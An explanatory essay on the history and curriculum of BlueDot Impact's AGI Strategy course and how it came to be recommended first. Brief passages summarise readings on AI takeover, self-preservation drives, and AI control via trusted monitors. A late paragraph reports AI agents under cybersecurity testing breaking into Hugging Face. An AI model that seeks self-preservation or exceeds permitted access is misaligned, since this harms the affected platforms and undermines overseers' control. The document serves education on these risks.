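# BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course and the case for learning strategy before specialising

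## BlueDot's courses before 2025: choosing a track first

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is a free, 25-hour online course for people who want to help make advanced AI go well. BlueDot, a nonprofit that trains people to work on AI and pandemic risks, recommends that most newcomers take it before a specialised course. This raises the question of whether newcomers should form a view of the whole problem before choosing a part of it to work on.

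Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better, although definitions vary. Strategy here means a view of how AI may develop, which dangers matter most, what could reduce them and who would have to act. Many people who want to reduce those dangers enter either technical AI safety or AI governance. Technical AI safety is research and engineering to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. BlueDot's early courses used the narrower term "alignment", which means making an AI system's goals match what people want. AI governance is work on the laws, institutions, company rules and international agreements that shape how AI is built and used.

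BlueDot taught both fields for years before it launched AGI Strategy in 2025. It taught them through cohort courses, in which members of a small group read alone on a fixed timetable and then meet to discuss the reading, led by a facilitator.

### From a reading group to a nonprofit

In 2020, people who asked how to learn about AI safety were usually told to read the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, or talk to researchers. The forum had no order, and beginners could not tell important posts from half-formed ones. Researchers had to explain the same ideas in one call after another, and less confident people never asked. Jamie Bernardi, a physics graduate and machine learning engineer, ran into the same difficulty with a reading group in Cambridge on technical safety papers. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and stopped coming, while experienced members kept repeating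 the basics.

Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, began planning an onboarding course for the reading group with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge. Erwan tried it with a couple of groups in the city. When the pandemic came, he opened applications online, and about 230 people from around the world applied. Ngo compiled and maintained the curriculum, and the programme became AGI Safety Fundamentals. By October 2021, its latest round had drawn about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

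Bernardi began running the courses in 2021. Bernardi (2023) recalled in *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, that he had meant to continue his own research at the same time, but demand soon made the courses his main work. He, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. The team came out of Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local group in a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and had also run a course on alternative proteins. BlueDot Impact's founding announcement said that a separate organisation would let the team work only on courses. The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* describes the 2021 activity as reading groups and counts a 2022 course with 400 participants as the first, although Ngo's curriculum had already been through earlier rounds online.

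Bernardi justified this kind of work by arguing that a field forms when people think about a problem within roughly the same framework. A curriculum supplies that framework by selecting and ordering scattered writing. It also gives critics something definite to argue with. He also thought that a course should choose its audience, because a group that tries to suit everyone doesn't work well for anyone.

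Some people already in AI safety doubted that the course was a good idea, because they had taught themselves from the original papers and thought serious newcomers could do the same. Bernardi agreed that anyone willing to do this would plausibly make a good researcher, but said that searching for the right papers took capable people a lot of time and that they could still miss the most important work. Others feared that the course would lead more people to build AGI by drawing attention to it. Bernardi replied that most applicants wanted to work on safety and that one course added little attention after the release of ChatGPT, though he accepted that this did not satisfy everyone.

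He also acknowledged that eight weeks at five hours a week would not turn a beginner into a machine learning engineer or a specialist in international relations. He added that because applicants were already interested in the subject, nobody could know which of their later steps they would have taken without the course.

### Eight weeks of reading and a project

The format changed little between 2021 and 2024. For about eight weeks, participants did set readings and exercises and met their group and facilitator for one and a half to two hours a week. They then spent roughly four weeks on a project of their own. The organisers grouped people by what they already knew. BlueDot Impact estimated that the early 2023 alignment round would take around four hours a week. A year later, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* listed about five hours a week, groups of around six, and a cost to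 BlueDot of roughly £600 per participant. (BlueDot had dropped "AGI" from the programme's name in mid-2023, making it AI Safety Fundamentals.) BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* explains that the courses were part-time because BlueDot expected the most ambitious and skilled people to have demanding jobs already.

Accounts differ on how many people stayed to the end. Bernardi, writing from memory, put completion, meaning attendance at all eight discussions, at close to 80%. Adam Jones, who developed the alignment course at BlueDot, gave lower figures in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024). He estimated that 44% of participants in the early 2023 alignment round attended the last taught session and 17% submitted a project. For the March 2024 round, the shares were 74% and 36%. Jones's figures are the safer guide because he compared the rounds directly and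 warned that the older attendance figure was only a best estimate. On his figures, topics near the end of a course reached noticeably fewer people than topics near the start.

### What an applicant had to decide

The governance course dates from late 2021. *AI Governance Course*, written by the organiser who launched it, says the field lacked an introduction that could take many people and still offer breadth, depth and information about careers. From then on, newcomers could choose between two courses, which BlueDot recruited for separately.

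For the alignment round of February to April 2023, BlueDot most wanted people who could go on to technical research, such as software engineers and students of mathematics, physics or computer science. It expected between a quarter and a half of participants to come from other backgrounds. The governance course had a separate application and round, from July to September. BlueDot wanted people with policy experience, people with technical skills who wanted to apply them to governance, and students or early-career applicants curious about the field. By 2024, BlueDot was using its governance page to advise technical applicants to take the alignment course instead if they wanted to study alignment research agendas.

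A person's background did not always determine which course to take. Engineers, for example, were welcome on either, but had to pick one before studying the case for either. In 2024 BlueDot expected to run the governance course every three to four months, so someone who chose poorly could lose a few months. They could still apply for the other course later, and BlueDot published both curricula for anyone to read.

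### The introduction inside each course

The two syllabuses overlapped more than their titles suggest. The table compares Ngo's curriculum for the early 2022 round with the governance outline BlueDot used in 2023.

| Week | Alignment | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning (optional) | None |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Introduction to AI and machine learning |
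| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Potential catastrophic risks from AI |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Challenges in achieving AI safety |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Standards and regulations |
| 5 | Breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check | Non-proliferation |
| 6 | Other approaches to safety research | International agreements |
| 7 | AI governance | Additional proposals |
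| 8 | Projects, several weeks later | Career advice, then projects |

The first half of Ngo's alignment course covered the motivations and arguments behind the field, and the second half covered technical proposals. In week 1, participants considered what AGI means and when it might arrive. One reading estimated the computing power needed to train a neural network as large as a human brain, and concluded that such training would probably be feasible within four decades.

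Week 2 covered how an AI system could come to have the wrong goals. Its designers may fail to specify what they want (the outer alignment problem), or they may specify it correctly but train a system that learns to pursue something else (the inner alignment problem). Another reading argued that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. A former participant pointed out that these readings assumed AGI would have large-scale goals, and Ngo replaced one of them with a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that argues for that assumption. Week 3 covered how such systems might cause a catastrophe and surveyed the kinds of work that might prevent one. The next three weeks were on technical methods.

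The 2023 version began the same way. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* assigned nearly two hours of reading on AGI, including pieces on forecasting and on the possibility that AI progress could suddenly accelerate.

Governance participants also spent three weeks on AI and its dangers before they came to policy. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* names conflict between powerful AI systems and human interests, AI-assisted bioterrorism, and wars that AI makes worse. The policy weeks then compared ways to deal with countries that do not regulate AI. A cautious group of countries could try to stay ahead through export controls on chips, better information security and immigration policy, and use its lead to reduce the risks. Or it could bring in more countries through treaties, with compliance checks that protect each side's secrets. Week 7 covered slowing down AI development and creating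 a "CERN for AI", a joint international laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. The week's readings in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* range from OpenAI's charter to Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

Both tracks had long taught this material, which is strategy in the sense used here, and BlueDot's 2025 redesign gave it a course of its own. Under the earlier courses, applicants had to commit to one field without a chance to compare the two. Alignment participants reached governance in week 7, and governance participants had a single week on the technical problem.

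### How well the introductions worked

One participant who published notes on the alignment course learned the vocabulary, the main threat scenarios and the rough approaches to a solution, and felt more confident questioning people who knew more. But the participant thought some weeks were a poor use of time for anyone who only wanted an overview. One topic in the readings was adversarial techniques for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge directly. The participant wrote that someone still trying to assess the risk probably does not need to understand these techniques. The participant also wanted more counter-arguments to the standard case for AI risk.

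That is one person's experience, though BlueDot's reviews contain related complaints. In March 2024 some participants, especially in less technical groups, found the readings on mechanistic interpretability (research into what the computations inside a neural network do) difficult. Jones still decided against splitting the course by technical skill. Very low ratings were rare, and they came about equally from people who found the content too easy and people who found it too hard.

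The next round had a more basic weakness. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that session 2, "What is AI alignment?", was the only session whose readings averaged four out of five or less. Some facilitators said that the course might not be clear enough about its focus on catastrophic risks. Jones agreed and blamed session 2 in particular. In interviews, most participants could recall the gist of the main techniques, but he said it was common for people not to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or to misunderstand which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought worth their effort.

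Jones himself said this was a subjective judgement, based on interviews, conversations with facilitators and project work. It still carries weight because he was responsible for the curriculum and because the gap was in the material meant to help people set priorities. It does not show that the gap called for a separate course. Jones's immediate remedy was to rewrite session 2. He was also considering changes to the structure, and in September 2024 he published a proposal for modular AI safety courses, according to BlueDot Impact's *Blog*.

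### A five-day introduction for everyone

BlueDot tried a general introduction before AGI Strategy existed. BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* describes a first round that ran from 2 to 6 December 2024, for three hours a day in small groups. Transformative AI means AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In April 2025, the curriculum in BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* started with how AI systems work, then covered what people are building and why, followed by the benefits AI could bring. BlueDot took applications on a rolling basis for 20 places.

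The course was easier to get into than the longer ones. By March 2025 BlueDot was running it almost weekly and accepting about 60 to 70% of applicants, compared with 47% for the governance course and 28% for the alignment course. Newcomers could now get a facilitated overview in a week without first choosing a field.

Intro to Transformative AI was missing from the portfolio that BlueDot Impact set out in 2025 and from the four facilitated courses it listed in 2026: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. AGI Strategy probably replaced it. Both are general courses for people of any background, and both have a five-day version, with five hours a day for AGI Strategy and three for the older course. But the lists show only that one course disappeared and the other appeared. The Future of AI, a two-hour self-study introduction from BlueDot Impact, may have taken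 over part of the older course's role.

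## The 2025 redesign and how AGI Strategy came to be placed first

In January 2025, while BlueDot was still running its five-day introduction, Adam Jones spent more than 100 hours on AI safety strategy. He read over 50 plans for making advanced AI safe and interviewed more than ten researchers. BlueDot Impact (2025) published the resulting list of strategies, which Jones updated in June. He guessed that anyone who understood the list would be in the top tenth of the AI safety community on strategy, which implies that he thought most people in the field had not studied the alternatives in much depth.

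### The strategies on Jones's list

Jones divided the strategies into international, domestic and other approaches. One international approach is for a coalition of responsible countries to safely build advanced AI before anyone else. The usual model is the "CERN for AI" that BlueDot's governance course already covered. Supporters could work towards it by making the United States and China more cooperative and democratic, or by helping cooperative democracies such as the UK and Australia catch up in AI.

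Countries could instead agree not to build certain systems and set up a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to enforce the agreement. Most proposals of this kind rely on compute governance, which uses control over AI chips and other hardware to monitor and limit AI development. A broad agreement might stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A narrower one might stop only states with high levels of terrorism or poor cybersecurity from building models that could help make bioweapons.

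Other plans assume that countries will compete whatever anyone proposes. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state deters its rivals from pursuing destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage the projects. The threats escalate from intelligence gathering to military strikes.

One domestic approach is for a company or government project to gain a lead and use it responsibly. In a common version, developers first build AI of roughly human ability that reliably does what people want, then use it to work out how to align superintelligence. The other approach, societal resilience, accepts that powerful AI is coming and tries to prepare society with better defences, stronger institutions and sturdier infrastructure. It depends less on cooperation between developers or countries, because it aims to help society survive if they fail to cooperate.

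Jones called one of the remaining approaches "muddle through doing generally good things". People who take it pursue many useful measures at once and hope that these add up to enough safety or that a clearer strategy emerges later. He also listed combinations of strategies, which he found people often forgot. For example, deterrence might stop most threats, and a resilient society might withstand the rest.

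Jones added that different strategies need different people. Technical researchers suit plans in which a responsible developer takes the lead, political experts suit deterrence and international agreements, and entrepreneurs suit societal resilience. If he was right, applicants whom BlueDot had been asking to choose between technical safety and governance were partly choosing between strategies. Jones thought the most promising path was probably for different groups to pursue different strategies at the same time, each doing what it was best at, with loose coordination. He did not conclude that everyone must settle on a strategy before starting work.

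### The difficulty of setting priorities

Jones also tried to build his own plan. In notes that BlueDot Impact published, he described 11 ways to do this and reported how several had gone.

The most systematic method started with a list of risks. For each risk, Jones defined the harm, imagined scenarios that could lead to it, broke each scenario into steps and looked for ways to block every step. In a bioterrorism scenario, a would-be attacker gains access to a capable AI system, gets instructions from it, buys materials, makes a pathogen and releases it. Developers could train the system to refuse to give the instructions. Governments could block the purchase by licensing equipment, and suppliers could help by flagging suspicious orders.

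The analysis soon became unmanageable. About five major risks produced some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. Jones used Anthropic's AI model Claude for a first pass, but struggled to get good lists of interventions from it. The method also worked badly for a gradual loss of control over AI, in which many systems go slightly wrong at once. Society could usually cope with any one of those failures, so the danger comes from how they interact.

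Turning the interventions into a strategy was harder still. The method favoured small fixes over larger changes that would address several problems at once. Some interventions conflicted. For example, restricting the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, works against widening access to AI. Others worked on different timescales or needed incompatible institutions. Jones had no clear way to decide which should come first.

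He had more success with milestones. His example began with making it technically possible to control advanced AI, then ensuring that developers deploy only systems they can control. After that, society would have to stop the owners of those systems from dominating everyone else and help most people keep some economic power as machines take over their work. The final milestone was a world of abundance where people use AI to tackle problems such as poverty. The milestones overlapped, since power could become concentrated while developers were still trying to coordinate. Even so, the exercise revealed some actions that would help with several milestones, including slowing deployment, training more people and building political relationships.

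Jones found that a single assumption about the future could also make one risk a higher priority and another a lower one. If AI capabilities jumped suddenly, researchers would have less time to study similar but weaker systems, which would make loss of control more likely. However, the jump might reduce misuse by shortening the period when AI can help attackers but cannot yet fix the weaknesses they exploit. Jones noted that readers might judge these effects differently.

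He also observed that most people drift towards approaches that match their background or ideology, and advised them to work out the best version of plans they knew less well. This is the closest his notes come to an argument for studying the whole field before specialising, but he was addressing people who write plans, and newcomers choosing a course may have different needs. Even after two and a half years in the field and 100 hours of focused work, he could not rank the interventions on his list, so a 25-hour course is unlikely to enable a beginner to do so.

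### Five layers of defence

BlueDot announced a new set of courses later in 2025. The announcement is undated, but in it BlueDot wrote that OpenAI had unveiled its o3 model "last December", meaning December 2024, and described AGI Strategy as upcoming. BlueDot was taking applications for the course by September 2025, so the announcement must date from earlier that year. Jones had left for Anthropic by then.

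BlueDot said it timed the redesign in response to o3, one of a new type of model that reasons through a problem before answering. o3's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot expected progress to continue at this pace and decided that its existing courses were not comprehensive enough.

Its staff then read the published work on AI safety strategy and interviewed more than 50 experts, far more than Jones had reported for January. They asked how soon AI would be capable enough to pose major risks, how costly it would be to keep such systems under control, and how quickly the most advanced capabilities would spread to people who would misuse them. They also asked whether AI would make it easier to attack society or to defend it, and how much evidence governments would need before acting.

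The experts disagreed widely about what to do. Those most worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control of AI training and deployment, while those most worried about a few people gaining too much power leaned towards fully decentralised training combined with a more resilient society.

BlueDot responded with a framework called defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, another may still hold. Nuclear reactors, for example, have both backup cooling systems and containment vessels. BlueDot proposed five layers for AI and named the kinds of people each would need.

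| Layer | Aim | Example measures | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop rogue, hostile or unsafe actors from building unacceptably dangerous AI | Compute governance, regulation, treaties | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
| Detect | Find out what AI systems can do before they cause harm | Capability tests, research into how models work, audits | Interpretability researchers, capability evaluators, compliance auditors |
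| Constrain | Keep AI systems under control even if they have dangerous capabilities | Alignment and control techniques, protection against users who try to bypass safeguards | Control engineers, alignment researchers, specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses |
| Withstand | Make society resilient to threats that AI makes worse | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity and cybersecurity experts, crisis responders |
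| Adapt | Manage social change and spread prosperity | Economic reform, new forms of governance | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

BlueDot argued that nobody knows which safeguards will hold, so the field needs "an entire defensive workforce", with many kinds of people working on every layer of defence. This layered framework let BlueDot plan its courses without deciding which experts were right. BlueDot accepted that people would disagree fiercely about what counts as dangerous, but thought the real debate was over how thick each layer should be.

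But that debate is much the same as the problem of priorities that Jones had been unable to solve. An expert who wants decentralised training may see a thick "prevent" layer as dangerous in itself, because it gives governments more control over AI. The five layers give newcomers a useful overview of the available work, but no way to decide which part matters most.

### AGI Strategy as one of four tracks

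The new portfolio had three levels. The starter level was The Future of AI, BlueDot's two-hour introduction, which was open to everyone. The foundational level had four parallel tracks:

- AGI Strategy, for leaders and entrepreneurs
- AI Governance, for policymakers
- Defensive Engineering, for people building resilient infrastructure and response systems
- Technical AI Safety, for machine learning engineers

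The advanced level would be intensive programmes on particular problems. The specialists BlueDot planned to hire would choose the subjects. They would also look for gaps in their fields, recruit and train people to fill them, and help those people find jobs. BlueDot planned to launch the foundational courses first and the rest of the portfolio over the following 12 months.

BlueDot's 2025 plan made AGI Strategy one of four parallel tracks, meant for people who might lead or start organisations. A machine learning engineer could go straight from the two-hour introduction to Technical AI Safety without taking AGI Strategy first.

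BlueDot Impact launched the AGI Strategy course alongside a $1 million fund. Two months later, it reported attracting 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for past or current ventures, and about $50 million in total. It invited a handful of them to in-person weeks to develop ideas for AI safety companies. By then it had awarded $130,000 in grants for work on AI insurance and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

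The portfolio did not develop entirely as planned, since Defensive Engineering was not among the courses that BlueDot Impact was running in 2026.

BlueDot also gained much more funding in 2025, when Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended that it receive $25,649,888 over three years. That is about $8.5 million a year, compared with the $5 million BlueDot says it raised in 2024. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists the money as general support under a programme to build the field of people working on global catastrophic risks. General support pays for an organisation's work as a whole, so the grant is not evidence that the funder favoured a particular order of courses.

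### How the recommended order appeared

By 20 March 2026, BlueDot's homepage listed AGI Strategy under the heading "Start here", according to a copy preserved in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact*. The description addressed people who knew that AI was "a huge deal" but were not sure what to do about it, a much wider audience than the leaders and entrepreneurs of the 2025 announcement.

BlueDot Impact used its firmest wording in a 2026 post about who should apply for Frontier AI Governance, the new name for its governance course. It wrote that it viewed completing AGI Strategy "as a prerequisite and not as a ticket". The post probably appeared before 26 April, because it sits below a post of that date in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), which appears to list posts from newest to oldest.

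"Prerequisite" literally means a requirement, which is stronger than the recommendation on BlueDot's course pages. But BlueDot used the sentence mainly to warn AGI Strategy graduates that they could still be turned down for the governance course, where it was rejecting about 75% of applicants. It wanted graduates to have built, written or worked on something in the field between the two courses, and told those whose main next step was another course that they might need more time.

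On 26 April, Li-Lian Ang, a BlueDot Impact staff member, wrote that AGI Strategy explains what advanced AI can do, what drives its progress, what the risks are and who controls its development. With that knowledge, people can make "informed decisions about how to contribute".

BlueDot Impact gave the broadest version of the advice in a summary of its website, in a copy from July 2026. It recommended AGI Strategy "as a starting point before other courses" and repeated the recommendation in the entry for Frontier AI Governance. Some of this text was probably out of date, since it gave the number of people trained as over 5,000, and BlueDot had already claimed more than 6,000 alumni on its homepage in March.

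By November the advice differed between the two specialised courses. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, taking AGI Strategy first is "not required, but strongly recommended". BlueDot explains that the technical course builds on context from AGI Strategy, and that participants get more from the course if they understand how its subject fits into the wider effort to make AI go well. It also accepts other preparation. Its description of suitable early-career applicants includes people who have engaged seriously with AI through AGI Strategy, a university group or their own reading.

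BlueDot Impact made no such recommendation for its governance course, *Frontier AI Governance*. It told applicants that "no previous BlueDot course is required" and that some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks would help. By then the course took around 40 hours, compared with 25 in the July summary. BlueDot gives no reason on its pages for the change in advice, and the old figures in the summary make it hard to tell when the change happened.

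BlueDot Impact wrote on its November homepage that "Most people start with the AGI Strategy course, then they specialize," but gave no figures. In December it said the course was for, among others, people heading for technical safety or governance roles "who want the strategic picture first". It told applicants who had not chosen a direction that the course would help them decide which problems matter most and which path suits their skills. The curriculum follows the same order, since the final unit BlueDot Impact published begins with choosing a focus and then moves on to more specialised courses.

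BlueDot widened its portfolio because AI was advancing quickly and because several layers of defence need many kinds of workers. It recommends AGI Strategy first because it expects people to learn more from a specialised course, and to choose their direction better, once they have seen the whole problem. The need for many kinds of workers does not imply that they should all start with the same course, since BlueDot's 2025 plan met that need with four parallel tracks. The case for the order therefore depends on whether a general course improves later learning and career choices, and BlueDot offers no comparison of people who took the courses in different orders.

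### Starting from a problem

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact advised people entering the field to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from the jobs that are open, "then choose one ...". The "Start here" section of its *About this blog* repeats this advice. BlueDot Impact also published a post by Ang, *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*, on 11 November.

This suits a course that helps people decide which problems matter. It also limits how long they should spend deciding, since BlueDot wants them to pick a problem and start working on it. Someone who already has a problem in mind, and good reasons for choosing it, has less to gain from a general introduction than someone still looking for a problem.

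Soon after AGI Strategy opened, BlueDot tried another way of matching people with problems. It had found that the course worked well for founders who already had expertise in an area and ideas that used it. To see whether it could direct other founders towards a shortlist of urgent projects, BlueDot studied a problem itself before recruiting anyone. It chose stockpiles of protective equipment for a severe pandemic, and within three weeks its team had interviewed more than 50 experts to learn what needed doing, who would pay for it and who could carry it out. BlueDot then began approaching experienced entrepreneurs with a specific threat, explaining why their skills were relevant and where the money might come from. BlueDot did most of the prioritising, which left the entrepreneurs a single proposal to judge.

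## What the course teaches and how it changed in 2026

Most people who take AGI Strategy have to work out for themselves which problem to take on, without a ready-made proposal like the one BlueDot gave its entrepreneurs. They have 25 hours to make a start.

The course has five units, and participants take either one a day or one a week. For each unit, they spend about three hours reading and writing alone, then join about eight others on Zoom for a two-hour discussion with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact runs many groups across time zones and places people according to when they are free.

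BlueDot built the course for experienced people in fields such as policy, security or engineering who want to redirect their skills, for people heading into safety or governance roles, and for ambitious newcomers. It promises participants an opinion on which threats matter, early ideas about solutions and concrete next steps, but not the kind of ranked plan that Adam Jones tried and failed to produce.

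### Who gets in

BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of its applicants. In its April 2026 post on admissions, it said it reads an application as evidence of how someone will behave in a small group working through hard material. It had rejected people with impressive CVs who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with modest job titles who were already active.

BlueDot used "active" to mean applying for roles, going to events, building things, writing or talking to people in the field. Applicants did not need a perfect plan, but "apply for fellowships", which appeared in dozens of applications every round, was too vague. BlueDot suggested they first ask themselves whether they were focused on frontier AI (the most capable systems) or on AI in general, whether they had a specific reason to take the course now, and whether they would act on it within six months.

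BlueDot also discouraged people from taking AGI Strategy if they wanted a different subject. The course does not prepare students for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or cover bias in hiring software or measures of fairness.

The same confusion seems to explain much of the governance course's higher rejection rate of 75%. BlueDot Impact said that most of the people it rejected had applied to the wrong course and were not bad candidates. It wanted people who had already engaged with the governance of frontier AI and could name a concrete gap in their knowledge that the course would fill.

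These criteria favour applicants who have already started to act, which is slightly at odds with BlueDot offering AGI Strategy to people without a direction. But someone can attend events and write about AI before knowing which danger matters most. BlueDot says the course is for people "new to working on AI safety, not new to thinking hard", and sends anyone who has not yet thought seriously about the risks to its two-hour introduction.

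### Studying without a place

Rejected applicants can still study the material, because BlueDot publishes the curriculum. They miss the discussion group, the alumni community and the support that comes with it, such as one-to-one advice.

They can also start their own group. Joshua Landes published BlueDot Impact's current terms for this in February 2026. Anyone may use and adapt the reading lists, exercises and discussion documents without asking, if they credit BlueDot and make clear who is running the course. BlueDot also shares its facilitator templates and asks organisers to report how many people finished and whether anyone stood out. A student society may advertise a course "based on" the curriculum, but it may not call it "the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course" or issue certificates in that name (BlueDot Impact, 2026).

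An official local cohort is harder to arrange. The organiser, whom BlueDot pays, must have facilitated for BlueDot before or know the field deeply. Every participant must pass the normal application review, and the cohort cannot go ahead if too few local applicants do.

Dillan, who applied to a cohort but did not get in, organised two online reading groups from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Each group covered one unit a day in an hour-long session, half the length of BlueDot's. Dillan has a non-technical background and wanted to learn the material and practise facilitating. An in-person cohort kept BlueDot's weekly timetable of three hours' study and two hours' discussion, according to its organisers' *Course Intake Form*.

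Other organisers changed the content. Abdullahi's *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* offered state and municipal officials five 90-minute sessions, each with two hours of preparation. The sessions followed BlueDot's spring units but focused on lost tax revenue from white-collar unemployment, cyber threats to city systems, and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Some of this is close to the compliance work that BlueDot tells applicants to study elsewhere. Abdullahi's version shows that the outline can serve people who will never change career, though it probably gives them a different view of what matters.

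### The spring 2026 syllabus

BlueDot estimated the time for every part of the preparation. The table totals these estimates, leaving out optional work. The estimates for unit 1 come from a March 2026 copy of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, and those for the other units come from the outline BlueDot was using in early April.

| Unit | Title | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing to a Better Future | 2 h 10 min |
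| 2 | Drivers of AI Progress | 2 h 55 min |
| 3 | Pathways to Harm | 2 h 15 min to 2 h 55 min |
| 4 | Defence in Depth | 2 h 15 min |
| 5 | Start Contributing | 2 h 45 min |
| | Total | 12 h 20 min to 13 h |

The time unit 3 takes depends on which threat a participant chose to study. Even the longest route takes two hours less than the 15 hours BlueDot asks people to set aside, which leaves some time for slow readers and optional texts. Unit 5, on choosing and planning a contribution, takes a little over a fifth of the total.

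**Unit 1** began with the future that participants wanted, then turned to the race to build AGI. In the readings on the race, *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* explores a route to safety that does not rely on tight central control. *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically* argues that good intentions are unlikely to survive commercial pressure, and *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* covers rivalry between states. Someone who thinks companies cannot restrain themselves might want governments to step in, but this rivalry gives governments their own reasons to race.

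**Unit 2** of BlueDot Impact's course covered why AI improves and how fast it might do so. Its opening readings included *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which explains progress through algorithms, data and computing power. Governments can try to control all three, so the technical explanation prepared participants for the policy material later in the course.

Most of the unit dealt with a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce even better systems. BlueDot gave two hours and 25 minutes to this and the wider question of whether progress would accelerate, ten minutes more than to the whole unit on defences. The emphasis makes sense if the answer changes what people should do. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has little time to train for a new profession or wait for a treaty, while someone who expects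 it in several decades can do both.

The required readings on acceleration in Unit 2 mostly explain why experts disagree. One of them, *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology*, looks for agreement between a scenario of very rapid progress and the view that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. BlueDot made the most openly sceptical texts optional, including *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* and *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. A participant who did only the required reading would know that sceptics exist but might not have read their full arguments.

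Unit 3 started with 55 minutes on the range of threats. Its readings cover bioterrorism, coups by small groups using AI, and takeover by AI systems themselves. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AI systems of roughly human ability could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* sorts dangers by the scale of the actor. Wide access to AI helps terrorists and other small groups, while tight restriction gives more power to the few companies or governments that keep access. Measures against one danger can therefore make the other worse.

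Participants then spent 35 minutes setting priorities and picked one of four threat pathways to study more closely:

- Power concentration took 50 minutes. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* are a summary of *AI 2027* and the text on coups that participants had already met in the overview.
- Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little as AI takes over work and decisions, took an hour and 25 minutes. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* includes *The Intelligence Curse*, co-written by Luke Drago, who BlueDot Impact says had been its governance specialist.
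- Catastrophic pandemics took 45 minutes.
- Critical infrastructure collapse took an hour and 25 minutes.

This choice made participants specialise a little in a course meant to come before specialisation. They made it after an hour and a half of preparation, and an engineer worried about power grids could go straight to infrastructure without studying anything else closely. Jones had noticed that people drift towards approaches that match their background, and free choice does little to correct that. BlueDot also taught all four threats in its technical course, where *Unit 5* sets one text on each, so people who skipped AGI Strategy could still learn about them there.

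Unit 4 reduced the five layers of BlueDot's 2025 framework to three: preventing dangerous training, constraining dangerous capabilities and withstanding dangerous actions. Some material on detection and adaptation was kept as optional reading.

The prevention readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* include two incompatible plans. An open letter calls for an international treaty that would slow the race to build AGI, with limits on the computing power used in training, a joint safety laboratory and a commission to check compliance. *The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that a national government will take charge of building AGI, which would be an attempt to win the race.

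The technical layer had the most time, at 50 minutes. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* covers alignment, the protection of model weights from theft, and AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm even if alignment fails. To control a model, a developer might have a weaker but trusted model monitor it, or require human approval for important decisions. Some developers may not bother with control, and it would probably not contain a superintelligent system. Its supporters present it as a way to gain time for work on alignment.

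BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* has one required reading for the last layer, *d/acc: one year later*, by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin wants people to build technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better biosecurity and cybersecurity, without giving central authorities more power. His approach is in tension with both plans in the prevention layer. BlueDot found the same split between central control and decentralisation among experts it interviewed in 2025, and it passed the disagreement on to participants in unit 4.

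Participants did not have to resolve the tension between these readings. One who wrote about them in mid-2026 strongly supported Buterin's approach and also called an international treaty urgent. A person can hold both views, but would have to explain how a global body could limit computing power without becoming the kind of central authority that Buterin distrusts.

In **Unit 5**, participants moved from forming opinions to making plans. They spent 35 minutes choosing a focus, an hour studying one area in more depth, and 70 minutes planning. The planning began with a ten-minute action plan template by Dewi Erwan, followed by about an hour of exercises. Participants could also write a one-page summary of their idea and read two hours of advice.

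### The syllabus of September 2026

By late September, BlueDot had rewritten the first four units. The outline in its *Unit 5* gives no times and no reasons for the changes, and none of the posts listed on its blog from April to November has a title about them. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the new headings.

Unit 1 became "The Race to AGI". It still includes the exercise on the future that participants want, but now also covers competition and coordination problems and the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants now have a real failure to respond to, whereas those in the spring mostly read arguments about what AI systems might do.

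Unit 2 changed less, although its last question went from whether progress will accelerate to how it could.

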